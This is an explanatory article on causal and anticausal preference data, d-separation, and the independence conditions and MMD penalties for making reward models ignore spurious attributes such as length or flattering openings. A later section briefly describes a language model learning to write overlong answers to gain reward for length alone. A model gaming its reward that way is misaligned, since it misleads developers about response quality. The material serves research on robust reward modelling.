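# Causal and anticausal direction in preference data, and the independence conditions each implies for reward models

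## Preference labels and the two possible causal directions

Preference data consist of pairs of texts, each with a label marking which text is better. Developers of large language models use these data to train a reward model, which gives a prompt and a response a single score, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly. In causal-direction data, the texts exist first and the label is based on them. In anticausal data, the label comes first and a person or a model writes the text to fit it. The two kinds of data can look identical in a file, but they require different checks on whether a reward model ignores irrelevant features, such as the length of a response.

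### From a pair of responses to a reward

In the usual setting, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model produces two responses to one prompt and a rater picks one. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) represents each comparison as the prompt, the two responses, and a binary preference label L, which is 1 if the rater picked the first response and 0 if the rater picked the second. Many datasets record the same information by labeling the responses "chosen" and "rejected".

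That record omits how strongly the rater preferred the chosen response and whether either response was right. Raters often use a graded scale. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes early work with eight grades, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, which the developers then reduced to a binary signal for training. "Chosen" is also a relative term, meaning only that the response was the better of the two, even if both were wrong or both were right.

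To turn such verdicts into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It assumes that each item i has a hidden strength s_i, greater than zero, and that a judge prefers i to j with probability s_i / (s_i + s_j). If one writes each strength as the exponential of an unbounded score, s_i = e^(r_i), and divides top and bottom by e^(r_i), the probability becomes

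P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j),

where σ is the logistic function. For two responses a and b to a prompt q, the scores are the rewards r(q, a) and r(q, b). Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Only the difference counts. Adding the same constant to both rewards changes nothing, and as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out, the constant can even vary from prompt to prompt. A reward of 3.1 therefore means nothing on its own.

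Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. For one pair the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(q, chosen) − r(q, rejected)),

and the developer minimises its average over the dataset. The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, 0.69 when the two tie, and 2.13 when the rejected response leads by 2. Each training step pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, and it pushes hardest on the pairs that the model has in the wrong order. The model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer, which converts the internal state at the end of the response into one number.

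A reward model can lower this loss by using any property that separates chosen from rejected responses, whether or not the rater cared about it. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example in which 80% of the winning responses are the longer ones, so a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A model that only added a fixed bonus to the longer response would do best with a bonus of log 4, about 1.39, because σ(1.39) = 0.8. Its average loss would fall from 0.69 to 0.50, even though it ignores content.

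A spurious attribute, written Z, is a property that the analyst wants the reward to ignore. Length is the standard example, and others include formatting and stock opening phrases. Reward can rise or fall with length. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), a plot for chosen answers to mathematics problems shows the average reward from several standard reward models falling markedly as the answers get longer. The models may be biased against length, or long solutions may contain errors more often. Distinguishing between these explanations requires answering a causal question about what the reward would have been if only the length had changed.

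### Causal graphs

A causal graph shows each variable as a node and each direct causal influence as an arrow. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* describes it as a picture of the data-generating process, meaning how the variables came to have the values in the data. Each arrow represents a mechanism. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) uses a common formulation in which each variable is a function of the variables with arrows into it and its own noise term. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value, which can change variables downstream of it but not those upstream.

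Graphs are useful with recorded data because they imply that certain variables should be independent, meaning that knowing one gives no information about the other. Independence can also be conditional, holding only among cases with the same value of a third variable. Two variables can be dependent even if neither causes the other.

Such dependence can come from a common cause, which is called confounding. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) imagine an online shop where books get more positive reviews than other goods, and where book buyers are also more likely to mark a review as helpful. Product type then affects both a review's sentiment and its helpfulness votes, so positive reviews get more votes. If product type were the only link between the two, the association would disappear among books alone. Preference data can be confounded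 in the same way. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe medical experts who write their own prompts. These experts ask niche questions, which draw responses full of jargon, and they also like detailed responses more than lay users do.

By contrast, conditioning on a collider, a variable with arrows coming in from two others, makes those two dependent even if they were independent before. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* uses an ear, nose and throat clinic as its example. Suppose that ear infections and throat infections each strike one person in ten, independently, and that the clinic sees everyone who has either infection and nobody else. The two infections are then strongly related among the clinic's patients. A patient without an ear infection must have a throat infection, while a patient with an ear infection has a throat infection only one time in ten.

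Selection builds the same effect into a dataset. Inclusion depends on two variables, which makes it a collider, and every record has the value "included". *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* defines the problem in these terms for medical studies. For text, Veitch and colleagues give the example of a dataset restricted to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, genre and score become associated in the sample. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, produce the effect deliberately by discarding some examples. This changes how often each combination occurs but leaves the texts and labels unchanged. A filter that dropped long responses unless they had won would similarly associate length with winning in a preference dataset.

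### Predicting an effect and predicting a cause

A machine-learning model predicts a target from an input, but the input need not be the cause of the target. Schölkopf and colleagues distinguish causal prediction, where the input causes the target, from anticausal prediction, where the target causes the input and the model has to infer the cause from its effect. They consider anticausal prediction ubiquitous and give the example of handwritten digit recognition. A person intends to write a 7, and that intention causes a hand movement that produces an image. The classifier receives the image and has to infer which digit the person intended.

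The distinction matters if, as Schölkopf and colleagues assume, the process that turns a cause into its effect carries no information about how often each cause occurs, and need not change when those frequencies change. In the digit example, the probability of an image given the digit then stays stable. But the classifier needs the probability of the digit given the image, which depends on the frequency of the digits through Bayes' rule. Suppose an ambiguous stroke appears in 2% of 7s and 1% of 1s. If 7s and 1s are equally common, the stroke is a 7 two times in three. On forms where the handwriting is the same but 1s are four times as common as 7s, it is a 7 only one time in three.

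In the causal direction, the classifier estimates the mechanism itself, so its target should stay the same when the mix of inputs changes. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of predicting splicing patterns from a genome, where the cell's splicing machinery may work in much the same way across species whose genomes differ. They present this stability as a plausible assumption about natural mechanisms and do not prove it. The assumption is less secure for human raters. Lambert notes that raters' preferences may shift as they label many examples in a row, in which case the mechanism depends partly on the inputs it receives.

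*Invariant Risk Minimization*, a 2019 paper by Arjovsky and colleagues, ends with a dialogue that treats digit recognition as causal rather than anticausal, because people made the labels after looking at the images. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) recounts this argument.

Asking how a particular dataset was produced largely resolves the disagreement. If an experimenter gives writers a list of digits to copy, the class causes the image. If the experimenter collects old scraps of handwriting and pays people to read them, the image causes the label. If a writer picks a digit, draws it and records which one it was, the writer's intention causes both the image and the recorded label. With suitable mechanisms, all three procedures can produce exactly the same table of images and labels. The table has only two variables, so it contains no conditional independence that could distinguish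 the procedures, and inferring the direction from the data alone requires extra assumptions.

### Assigning a direction to preference data

*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) gives a working rule for language data. The item that came first and was then used to produce the other is typically the cause. Coming first is not enough, because if both items derive from a third thing, their order in time doesn't show that one caused the other.

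Jin and colleagues support the rule with an interventional test. If someone had changed the cause, the annotation process could have produced a different effect, whereas changing the effect would not have changed the cause.

The same prediction task can be causal or anticausal, depending on how the labels were produced. Predicting intent from a message is anticausal if writers stated their intent before writing, but causal if strangers read the finished messages and guessed the intent. A single product review can support both kinds of prediction. The writer's opinion of the product produced the text, so predicting that opinion is anticausal, while predicting other shoppers' helpfulness votes is causal because they voted in response to the text.

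Classifications based on subject matter alone are less reliable, because the causal direction depends on who assigned the label and when. Grunenwald and colleagues treat the topic of a news article as an effect of its wording but the genre of a film as a cause of its plot description. Both readings are defensible, yet a sports reporter sets out to write about sport much as a blurb writer sets out to describe a thriller.

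The causal direction is clearer in preference data, provided the developer has documented the procedure. When a rater compares two finished answers, the data are in the causal direction because the rater produces the label by reading the answers. Adding three paragraphs to the losing answer beforehand might have flipped the label, but changing the label afterwards would not alter either answer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar draw arrows from the prompt and responses to two unobserved rewards that the rater assigns, and from those rewards to the label. Liu and colleagues also treat the label as an effect of the responses in their graph.

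Preference data are anticausal when the label is set first and the text is generated to match it. For example, a developer who wants pairs with a clear loser can tell a language model to answer a prompt well, tell it separately to answer the same prompt badly, and store the deliberately bad answer as "rejected" without asking anyone to compare the two. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) builds pairs this way, taking the label from the instruction and not scoring the answers afterwards. If the developer had given the instruction to write badly for the other answer, the texts would have been different. But if an editor polished the bad answer until it was excellent, it would still be labelled "rejected".

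In this second procedure, the label must mean the role that the developer assigned before the writing began, because changing the word "rejected" in the finished file would not improve the answer. But the stored word matches the assigned role, so the two carry the same information and can be treated as one variable.

Length can be correlated with the label in either dataset. A rater may prefer an answer simply because it is longer, or because it is more thorough and therefore longer. A model instructed to be unhelpful may stop after one sentence, in which case the label has helped to cause the length. Yang and colleagues try to limit such side effects by keeping the two instructions almost identical, for instance with "harmless" in one and "harmful" in the other, so that the answers differ as little as possible in other ways.

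Suppose the chosen response is the longer one in 80% of pairs in both datasets. The Bradley–Terry loss is the same function in each, and a model that used length alone would learn the same bonus of 1.39 for the longer response. But a reward model that should ignore length may have to meet a different condition in each dataset. Veitch and colleagues show, for single labelled texts, that the condition depends on the causal graph. Under some graphs, the scores should be independent of the spurious attribute across the whole dataset, and under others, only among texts with the same label.

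## How each causal graph implies its own independence condition

Veitch and colleagues derive both conditions from one requirement: changing only the spurious attribute should leave the model's output the same. Let X be a text, and let X(z) be the text that would have existed had Z taken the value z, all else equal. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′, and for all texts except perhaps a set of probability zero.

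Suppose Z records whether an answer opens with a compliment to the user. X(1) is the answer with the compliment, X(0) is the same answer without it, and an invariant reward model gives both the same score. The two scores must match for every answer. Equal averages would not be enough, because the compliment could still raise some answers' scores and lower others'.

A dataset contains only one version of each text, so nobody can check the definition on it directly. Creating a second version is easy when the only change is deleting a compliment. But Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Reward Hacking* how hard it is to turn a response of length 100 into the version of length 50 that would have existed instead. Veitch and colleagues therefore look for consequences of invariance that they can check in ordinary data.

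### The three parts of a text

They divide the text by cause and effect, without trying to name the topics or tones involved:

- The Z-free part, X_Z^⊥, is whatever Z does not affect.
- The label-free part, X_L^⊥, has no causal link to the label. It does not affect the label in causal-direction data, and the label does not affect it in anticausal data.
- The entangled part, X_{L∧Z}, is the remainder. Z affects it, and it is either a cause or an effect of the label.

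*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the division with wildlife photographs, where the label is the species and Z is the background. The pixels showing the animal are Z-free, and the pixels showing snow or grass are label-free. A bear's fur colour is entangled because it depends on both the species and the habitat.

Text has entangled parts too. Veitch and colleagues discuss product reviews where Z is sentiment and the label is helpfulness votes. An enthusiastic writer may go into more detail, which readers may find helpful. An invariant model has to ignore that detail, even though it is part of what makes the review helpful.

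A model is counterfactually invariant exactly when its output depends on the Z-free part alone. Each text has a list of possible versions X(z), one for each value of Z, and the actual value of Z only determines which one ends up in the dataset. If the output depended on Z once the list was fixed, two versions on the same list would get different outputs, which would violate the definition of counterfactual invariance. So the output depends only on what the versions have in common, and Z does not affect that. The proof by Veitch and colleagues assumes that Z is discrete, such as a yes-or-no flag, or meets a similar technical condition.

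This result replaces a question about unseen texts with one about recorded variables. If the Z-free part of the text is independent of Z in the data, so is the output of every invariant model. If that independence holds only among texts with the same label, the output is guaranteed to be independent of Z only among those texts.

### Reading the conditions from the graphs

A rule called d-separation identifies the independence conditions that a causal graph implies. *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects*, a 2012 paper by Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins, states it in terms of paths, which are sequences of arrows joining two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C is open until the analyst conditions on B. A collider A → B ← C is closed until the analyst conditions on B or on something downstream of B. A longer path is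 open only if it is open at every step. When all paths between two variables are closed, the two are independent given the variables the analyst has conditioned on.

In anticausal data, the graph has the arrows

L → X_Z^⊥, L → X_{L∧Z}, Z → X_{L∧Z}, Z → X_L^⊥.

The label and Z may also be associated through an unobserved confounder U or a selection filter S.

The only arrow touching the Z-free part comes from L, so every path from that part to Z goes through L. With confounding, the path X_Z^⊥ ← L ← U → Z is open, so a model that uses only the Z-free part will usually have scores related to Z over the whole dataset. Conditioning on L closes the path. With selection, the path is X_Z^⊥ ← L → S ← Z. The filter opens the collider at S, but conditioning on L closes this path too. L is never a collider on these paths, because one of its arrows points to the Z-free part, so conditioning on it cannot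 open any of them. An invariant model therefore satisfies the label-conditional independence condition, f(X) ⊥ Z | L.

*Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) uses the example of chest X-rays. The label is pneumonia, Z is the patient's sex, and both affect the image. Suppose pneumonia is more common among the men in the data. A model that responds only to signs of pneumonia will then correctly give men higher scores on average. But among patients who have pneumonia, its scores will have the same distribution for men and women.

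In causal-direction data, the arrows between the text and the label point the other way:

X_Z^⊥ → L, X_{L∧Z} → L, Z → X_{L∧Z}, Z → X_L^⊥.

With confounding but no selection, two paths connect the Z-free part, X_Z^⊥, to Z. One is X_Z^⊥ → L ← U → Z and the other is X_Z^⊥ → L ← X_{L∧Z} ← Z. The label L is a collider on both paths, so both are closed unless we condition on it. An invariant model therefore satisfies the marginal independence condition, f(X) ⊥ Z. Conditioning on the label would open both paths and make an invariant model's scores depend on Z.

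The marginal condition still holds if Z affects the label directly, because L is then also a collider on the path X_Z^⊥ → L ← Z. Wang and colleagues include the arrow Z → L in their graph for reward models to represent raters biased by attributes like length, and they derive the same condition.

Selection changes the result. The filter S is downstream of both L and Z, and every text in the dataset has passed it, which opens the path X_Z^⊥ → L → S ← Z. The marginal condition no longer follows. Conditioning on the label closes this path, because L is the middle of a chain there, but it also opens the path through the entangled part, where L is a collider. The label-conditional condition therefore needs a further assumption, that the association between Z and the label is "purely spurious". Veitch and colleagues define this as

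L ⊥ X | X_Z^⊥, Z.

Given Z and the Z-free part of the text, the rest of the text provides no further information about the label. If this holds because there is no entangled route from Z to the label, and there is no confounding, then an invariant model satisfies f(X) ⊥ Z | L, as in anticausal data.

In the earlier example, a filter drops long responses unless they won. If length did not influence the raters, the label-conditional condition applies to the filtered data, even though the texts existed before the labels. It does not apply if raters also favoured length. When causal-direction data has both confounding and selection, neither condition follows in general, because conditioning on the label opens the path through U, while not conditioning on it leaves the path through S open.

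### The same conditions from adjustment sets

*Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, by Fawkes and Evans (2023), reaches these conditions by another route. It uses valid adjustment sets, which statisticians rely on to estimate causal effects from recorded data. A set of variables C is valid for Z and the model's output if comparing texts with the same C, and then averaging over the values of C, gives the true effect of Z:

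P(f(X(z)) = y) = Σ_c P(f(X) = y | C = c, Z = z) P(C = c).

Among texts with the same C, the output that a text would have had under a given value of Z is then unrelated to the value it really had. If f is also invariant, independence follows in four steps:

P(f(X) = y | C = c, Z = z′)
= P(f(X(z′)) = y | C = c, Z = z′)
= P(f(X(z′)) = y | C = c, Z = z)
= P(f(X(z)) = y | C = c, Z = z)
= P(f(X) = y | C = c, Z = z).

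The first and last steps hold because a text with Z = z is the version X(z). The second holds because C is a valid adjustment set, and the third follows from invariance. So f(X) ⊥ Z | C for every valid adjustment set C.

The remaining task is to find a valid set in each graph. Shpitser and colleagues prove that C is valid if it closes every non-causal path from Z to the output and contains no variable on or downstream of a causal path from Z to the output. Here the output is a node with arrows coming in from all three parts of the text.

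In the anticausal graph, L meets both requirements. Conditioning on L blocks paths such as Z ← U → L → X_Z^⊥ → f(X), and L is not downstream of anything that Z affects on the way to the output. Setting C = {L} therefore gives the label-conditional independence condition.

In the causal graph with confounding, the non-causal paths are already closed at the collider L, the label, so the conditioning set C can be empty, which gives the marginal condition. Adding L to C would fail both tests, because conditioning on L opens the path through U, and L is downstream of the entangled part, which carries an effect of Z to the output. With selection, the data are already conditioned on S, and adding L to C works only if Z has no causal influence on the label. The derivation therefore needs a purely spurious association to pass the second test.

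This argument does not require a discrete Z, so it covers attributes such as length without rounding. It also works for graphs that Veitch and colleagues did not consider. Like theirs, it shows that invariance implies independence, but the converse does not hold, because a model can satisfy the independence condition without being invariant.

### Other graphs and other conditions

Researchers on algorithmic fairness study the same conditions under different names. Veitch and colleagues note that if Z is a protected attribute such as race or sex, counterfactual invariance is counterfactual fairness, the marginal condition is demographic parity, and the label-conditional condition is equalized odds. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites work that retrains reward models under constraints of all three kinds.

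*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) adds a third condition, for data selected on the text itself. Its example is a bank that has records only for people who chose to work with it, where that choice depends on both their finances and their protected class. A preference dataset would have the same structure if the developer filtered answers by both length and correctness before labelling them. The filter then links the Z-free part directly to Z, and conditioning on the label does not break the link. If Z has no influence of its own on the label, an invariant model instead satisfies calibration, L ⊥ Z | f(X), so texts with the same score are equally likely to have a good label whatever their Z.

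Anthis and Veitch tested this on a dataset of personal incomes, to which they added a simulated protected class and three kinds of bias. When the bias was in the recorded labels, the invariant predictor had a demographic parity gap of −0.0005 and an equalized odds gap of 0.09. When the bias came from selection on the label, the demographic parity gap was 0.13 and the equalized odds gap was −0.002. They built the biases to match their graphs, so the results confirm the derivation but cannot show which graph fits a real dataset.

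Both of the original graphs also assume that Z and the Z-free part have no common cause. In preference data, the prompt could be a common cause if hard questions get answers that are both longer and more often wrong. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) studies a similar problem, in which the relevant content varies between data sources and only conditions that also hold the source fixed remain valid. It also proves that no single independence condition is correct for every kind of relationship between an attribute and a label.

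### Two worked examples

For an example in the causal direction, let Q = 1 if an answer is correct, Z = 1 if it opens with a compliment, and L = 1 if a rater approves of it. Q and Z are independent, and each equals 1 with probability 1/2. The rater approves of 10% of wrong answers without a compliment, 50% of answers that are either correct or complimentary but not both, and 90% of correct answers with a compliment. A score equal to Q is counterfactually invariant because adding a compliment does not change whether an answer is correct.

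Half of the plain answers are correct, and so are half of the complimentary ones, so the score satisfies the marginal condition. Among approved answers, however, the proportion that are correct is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83 for plain answers, and
0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64 for complimentary ones.

A plain answer had little chance of approval unless it was correct, while a compliment could make up for a mistake.

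In an anticausal example, a developer tosses a fair coin to set the label L, then asks a writer for a good answer if L = 1 or a bad one if L = 0. Of the good answers, 90% are correct and 80% open with a compliment, compared with 10% and 20% of the bad ones. Correctness (Q) and the compliment (Z) are independent given L.

This time Q satisfies the label-conditional condition. Among good answers, 90% are correct with or without a compliment. Over the whole dataset, however, 80% of answers with a compliment are good, so the proportion of them that are correct is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, compared with 0.26 for answers without one.

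| Proportion of answers that are correct | Z = 0 | Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal direction, all answers | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Causal direction, L = 1 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Causal direction, L = 0 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Anticausal, all answers | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Anticausal, L = 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Anticausal, L = 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the anticausal data, a classifier trained only to predict the label learns to use the compliment rather than relying on Q alone, because the most accurate estimate of P(L = 1) for a correct answer is 0.97 with a compliment and 0.69 without one. To prevent this, a developer needs to impose a condition that Q itself satisfies.

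Imposing the wrong condition can remove all of the useful signal. Suppose that, in the causal example, the developer imposes the label-conditional condition on a score computed from Q and Z without added randomness. Among approved answers, 83% of the plain ones are correct, compared with 64% of the complimentary ones. A score that distinguished correct answers from wrong ones would have different distributions in these two groups, so only a constant score meets the condition.

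A developer might enforce a weaker version that only equalizes averages. Makar and D'Amour note that people often evaluate these conditions this way. In the causal example, this weaker constraint produces a bonus for compliments, which it was meant to make the reward ignore. The score Q + 0.19Z has equal averages within each label group because the added 0.19 exactly fills the gap between 0.83 and 0.64 among approved answers, and between 0.36 and 0.17 among the others.

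The marginal condition causes similar problems in the anticausal example. Apart from a constant, only scores that depend solely on whether Q equals Z satisfy it. Such a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones when there is a compliment and below them when there is not, or the reverse. It is also useless for predicting the label, since Q equals Z in 74% of both good and bad answers. If the developer equalizes only the average scores, Q − 0.48Z passes, but it penalizes an opening compliment almost half as much as it rewards correctness.

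A short calculation shows why a model can rarely satisfy both conditions. If f(X) ⊥ Z | L and both L and Z are binary, then for any set of scores A,

P(f ∈ A | Z = 1) − P(f ∈ A | Z = 0)
= [P(L = 1 | Z = 1) − P(L = 1 | Z = 0)] × [P(f ∈ A | L = 1) − P(f ∈ A | L = 0)].

The marginal condition requires the left side to be zero for every A. So either Z and the label are unrelated, in which case there was no spurious correlation to remove, or the score carries no information about the label.

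Makar and D'Amour give a further reason to prefer the label-conditional condition in anticausal data. A model's overall loss is the average of its losses in the four groups defined by L and Z, weighted by group size. Under the label-conditional condition, the loss within each label is the same for both values of Z. The overall loss therefore stays the same if compliments become more or less common among good or bad answers, as long as the mix of labels stays fixed. In the example, Q agrees with the label 90% of the time however the writer uses compliments. Makar and D'Amour also show that the marginal condition conflicts with this kind of stability.

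Causal-direction data can produce the same table as the anticausal example. Suppose raters judge only correctness, approving 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, while compliments occur at random in half of all answers. The developer then keeps every answer with L = Z and a random quarter of the rest. The filtered dataset has exactly the anticausal proportions, and the label-conditional condition is the right one. Knowing that the text came before the label is therefore not enough to choose a condition. The developer also has to know how Z and the label came to be related.

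The original causal example also exposes a gap in the definition of a purely spurious association. Q and Z are the only relevant properties of the text in that example, so once they are known, the rest of the text gives no further information about the label. The formula L ⊥ X | X_Z^⊥, Z therefore holds, and there is no confounding. Yet the label-conditional condition fails for Q because the compliment influences the rater.

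Later papers describe the assumption more strictly, which excludes this case. Schrouff and colleagues call a dependence purely spurious if it arises only from non-causal paths, and Anthis and Veitch explain that this means an intervention on the attribute would not affect the label, or vice versa. The derivation for selected data requires this stricter meaning. This is a strong assumption for preference data, since it fails whenever raters like long answers partly because they are long.

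Reweighting the data before training does not avoid the choice between independence conditions. Schrouff and colleagues study joint balancing, which weights each example by P(L)P(Z)/P(L, Z) to make the label and Z independent. This works in the anticausal example, where half of the answers are then correct at either value of Z. In the causal example, it breaks an independence that held before. After balancing, 60% of plain answers and 40% of complimentary ones are correct, because the weights depend on both the label and Z and so act like a selection filter. For causal-direction data with a purely spurious association, Schrouff and colleagues recommend imposing the marginal condition without balancing first.

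### Turning the conditions into training penalties

To impose a condition during training, a developer needs a number that measures how far the model is from satisfying it. Veitch and colleagues use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two distributions. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) defines MMD as the largest difference between a function's average values under the two distributions, across all functions in a certain class. The class is determined by a kernel k(a, b), which measures how similar two values are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2h²), where the bandwidth h sets how close two values must be to count as similar.

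In practice, developers work with the square of this distance. If A and A′ are independent draws from a distribution P₀, and B and B′ are independent draws from P₁, then

MMD²(P₀, P₁) = E[k(A, A′)] + E[k(B, B′)] − 2E[k(A, B)].

This compares the similarity of scores within each group to their similarity across the groups. An estimate from data replaces each expectation with an average over pairs of different texts. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) explains that two different distributions can have an MMD of zero under some kernels, but not under characteristic kernels, such as the Gaussian.

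For a binary label and a binary attribute, Veitch and colleagues define the two penalties as

marginal penalty = MMD(P(f(X) | Z = 0), P(f(X) | Z = 1))

conditional penalty = MMD(P(f(X) | Z = 0, L = 0), P(f(X) | Z = 1, L = 0)) + MMD(P(f(X) | Z = 0, L = 1), P(f(X) | Z = 1, L = 1)).

With a characteristic kernel, each penalty is zero exactly when its condition holds. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 and squared MMD, the invariant score Q has a marginal penalty of 0 and a conditional penalty of 0.06 in the causal example. In the anticausal example, its marginal penalty is 0.18 and its conditional penalty is 0. Choosing the wrong penalty therefore penalizes Q, the score the developer wants.

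The penalty enters training as a second term in the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × penalty.

The number λ sets how much accuracy on the training data the developer will give up to satisfy the condition. The developer trains the model in small batches and estimates the penalty anew on each one. Veitch and colleagues used batches of 1,024 texts, a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 10, and values of λ from 0 to 128. Computing the conditional penalty requires dividing each batch into four groups, some of which may be small. With the proportions of the anticausal example, only about 102 of the 1,024 texts would be good answers without a compliment.

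Wang and colleagues add the marginal penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss of a reward model. Since length takes many values, they sort responses into M bins by length and add up the MMD between the score distributions of every pair of bins:

total loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ Σ_{m,m′} MMD(P_m(r), P_{m′}(r)),

where P_m(r) is the distribution of rewards in bin m. They also test a version that computes the penalty separately for chosen and rejected responses. This resembles the label-conditional condition, although "chosen" describes a response only in relation to the other one in its pair.

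Labels with many possible values, such as detailed ratings, are harder to handle because each value needs its own comparison. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022) proposes a different measure of conditional independence for training, CIRCE, which avoids these separate comparisons.

The choice of condition greatly affected accuracy in an experiment by Kaur and colleagues on photographs of toys, in which the lighting was related to the type of toy. With a penalty that held both the label and the data source fixed, as their graph required, the model correctly classified 85.4% of images from an unseen source, compared with 72.7% with the marginal penalty. Increasing λ under an incorrect condition eventually reduced accuracy to below 40%. A very large λ can favour a model that gives every input the same score, since a constant score makes both penalties zero.

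## What satisfying the condition does and does not guarantee

A model can satisfy its graph's independence condition without being invariant to the spurious attribute, because the condition concerns the distribution of scores in groups of texts. Changing the attribute could change every individual score and still leave a group's distribution the same.

### Independence without invariance

Fawkes and Evans show how wide this gap can be in an example with only two variables, Z and a binary output that Z may affect. Suppose Z = 1 if an answer opens with a compliment, and the output is a high or low reward. Each answer then belongs to one of four types, according to how its reward would respond to the compliment. Suppose also that a proportion p of answers get a low reward at either value of Z, so that the reward is independent of Z. The types must then occur in these proportions, for some number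 λ:

| Type of answer | Reward if Z = 0 | Reward if Z = 1 | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always low | low | low | λ |
| Always high | high | high | 1 − 2p + λ |
| Helped by the compliment | low | high | p − λ |
| Harmed by the compliment | high | low | p − λ |

The compliment leaves the reward unchanged for a proportion 1 − 2p + 2λ of the answers. The data determine p but not λ, which can lie anywhere between max(0, 2p − 1) and p. If half of the rewards are low (p = 1/2), the proportion of unchanged rewards can be anything from 0 to 1.

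A reward model can satisfy the marginal independence condition exactly even if adding or removing a compliment would change the reward of every answer. Suppose a model gives casual answers a high reward if they contain a compliment and a low one otherwise, and does the reverse for formal answers. If half of the answers with compliments are casual, and half of those without, then half of each group gets a high reward, so the reward is independent of whether an answer contains a compliment.

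An analyst who recorded which answers were casual could find this pattern by repeating the check within each style, but the same pattern can occur with a property that nobody recorded. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions, however large, bounds the probability that the output stays the same. Their proof adds other variables to the example, all independent of Z and the output. Every independence condition then holds, and the proportion of unaffected answers can still be anything from 0 to 1. When one output is rare, its rarity does set a bound. If only 10% of rewards are low at either value of Z, at least 80% of answers must be unaffected.

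Fawkes and Evans also show that, among discrete causal models satisfying the independence conditions, the invariant ones have measure zero. In the example, invariance requires λ to equal p exactly, which is one point in an interval. This result is less worrying in practice than the missing bound, because a developer would usually accept a nearly invariant model, and values of λ close to p are not so rare.

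They also show that in almost all discrete causal models, a function is invariant only if Z does not affect its inputs. One exception is when Z adds exactly 2 to a number. Odd numbers stay odd and even numbers stay even, so a function that depends only on whether the number is odd or even is invariant. It would not be invariant if Z sometimes added 1.

If the attribute Z affects every input, the only invariant output is almost always a constant. How much invariance restricts a reward model depends on the attribute. Deleting an opening compliment leaves the other sentences unchanged, so an invariant model can use them. Halving an answer's length may change nearly every sentence, leaving little of the text for an invariant model to use.

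### What the condition does establish

The condition guarantees a weaker, distributional form of invariance. Fawkes and Evans prove that if C is a valid adjustment set, the output is independent of Z given C exactly when changing Z would leave the distribution of outputs the same among texts with the same C. Under the causal graph with confounding, C can be empty. The marginal condition then means that adding a compliment to every answer would produce the same overall distribution of rewards as removing it from every answer. In anticausal data, the label-conditional independence condition gives the same guarantee separately among good answers and among bad answers. Both conditions rule out a fixed bonus for compliments, but they still allow compliments to raise the rewards of some answers and lower those of others if the gains and losses offset each other.

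Veitch and colleagues point out that even this guarantee can fail, because Z can still affect the output if the graph omits a common cause of Z and the text, or if some values of Z never occur in the training data. For example, if no training answer is longer than 500 words, rewards might be unrelated to length up to that point but rise with length beyond it. A language model that learned to write 2,000-word answers could then earn higher rewards for length alone, even though the reward model passed every check on the original data.

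Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is not sufficient for invariance. They attribute the gap to a fundamental limit of observational data, and describe the condition as in some sense the closest available proxy for invariance. They also report that imposing the matching condition made their text classifiers less sensitive to edits. This is compatible with Fawkes and Evans's result, which shows only that the condition cannot certify invariance. *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors* (Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues, 2022) adds that enforcing a consequence of invariance need not bring a model closer to invariance.

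Quinzan and colleagues give a sufficient condition for a distributional form of invariance. It requires a stronger independence from both Z and other recorded variables, and an assumption that the recorded values determine the hidden noise behind a text. Under that assumption, a given long answer has only one possible short version. No data can test the assumption, and they note that any guarantee of invariance from observational data requires a comparably strong one.

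The alternative is to create the missing versions. Demir and colleagues built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention, and found that a widely used type of reward model gave the same response a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person. This method tests individual cases directly, but it requires making the edit, which is harder for length than for a mention of race or gender.

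### Accuracy when the spurious association changes

Veitch and colleagues also state a theorem about the practical benefit of invariance on new data. They call two distributions causally compatible if they have the same causal graph and the same proportion of each label, and differ only in the confounder's distribution or the selection filter. The association between compliments and good answers may weaken or reverse from one distribution to the other, but the process linking text and label stays the same.

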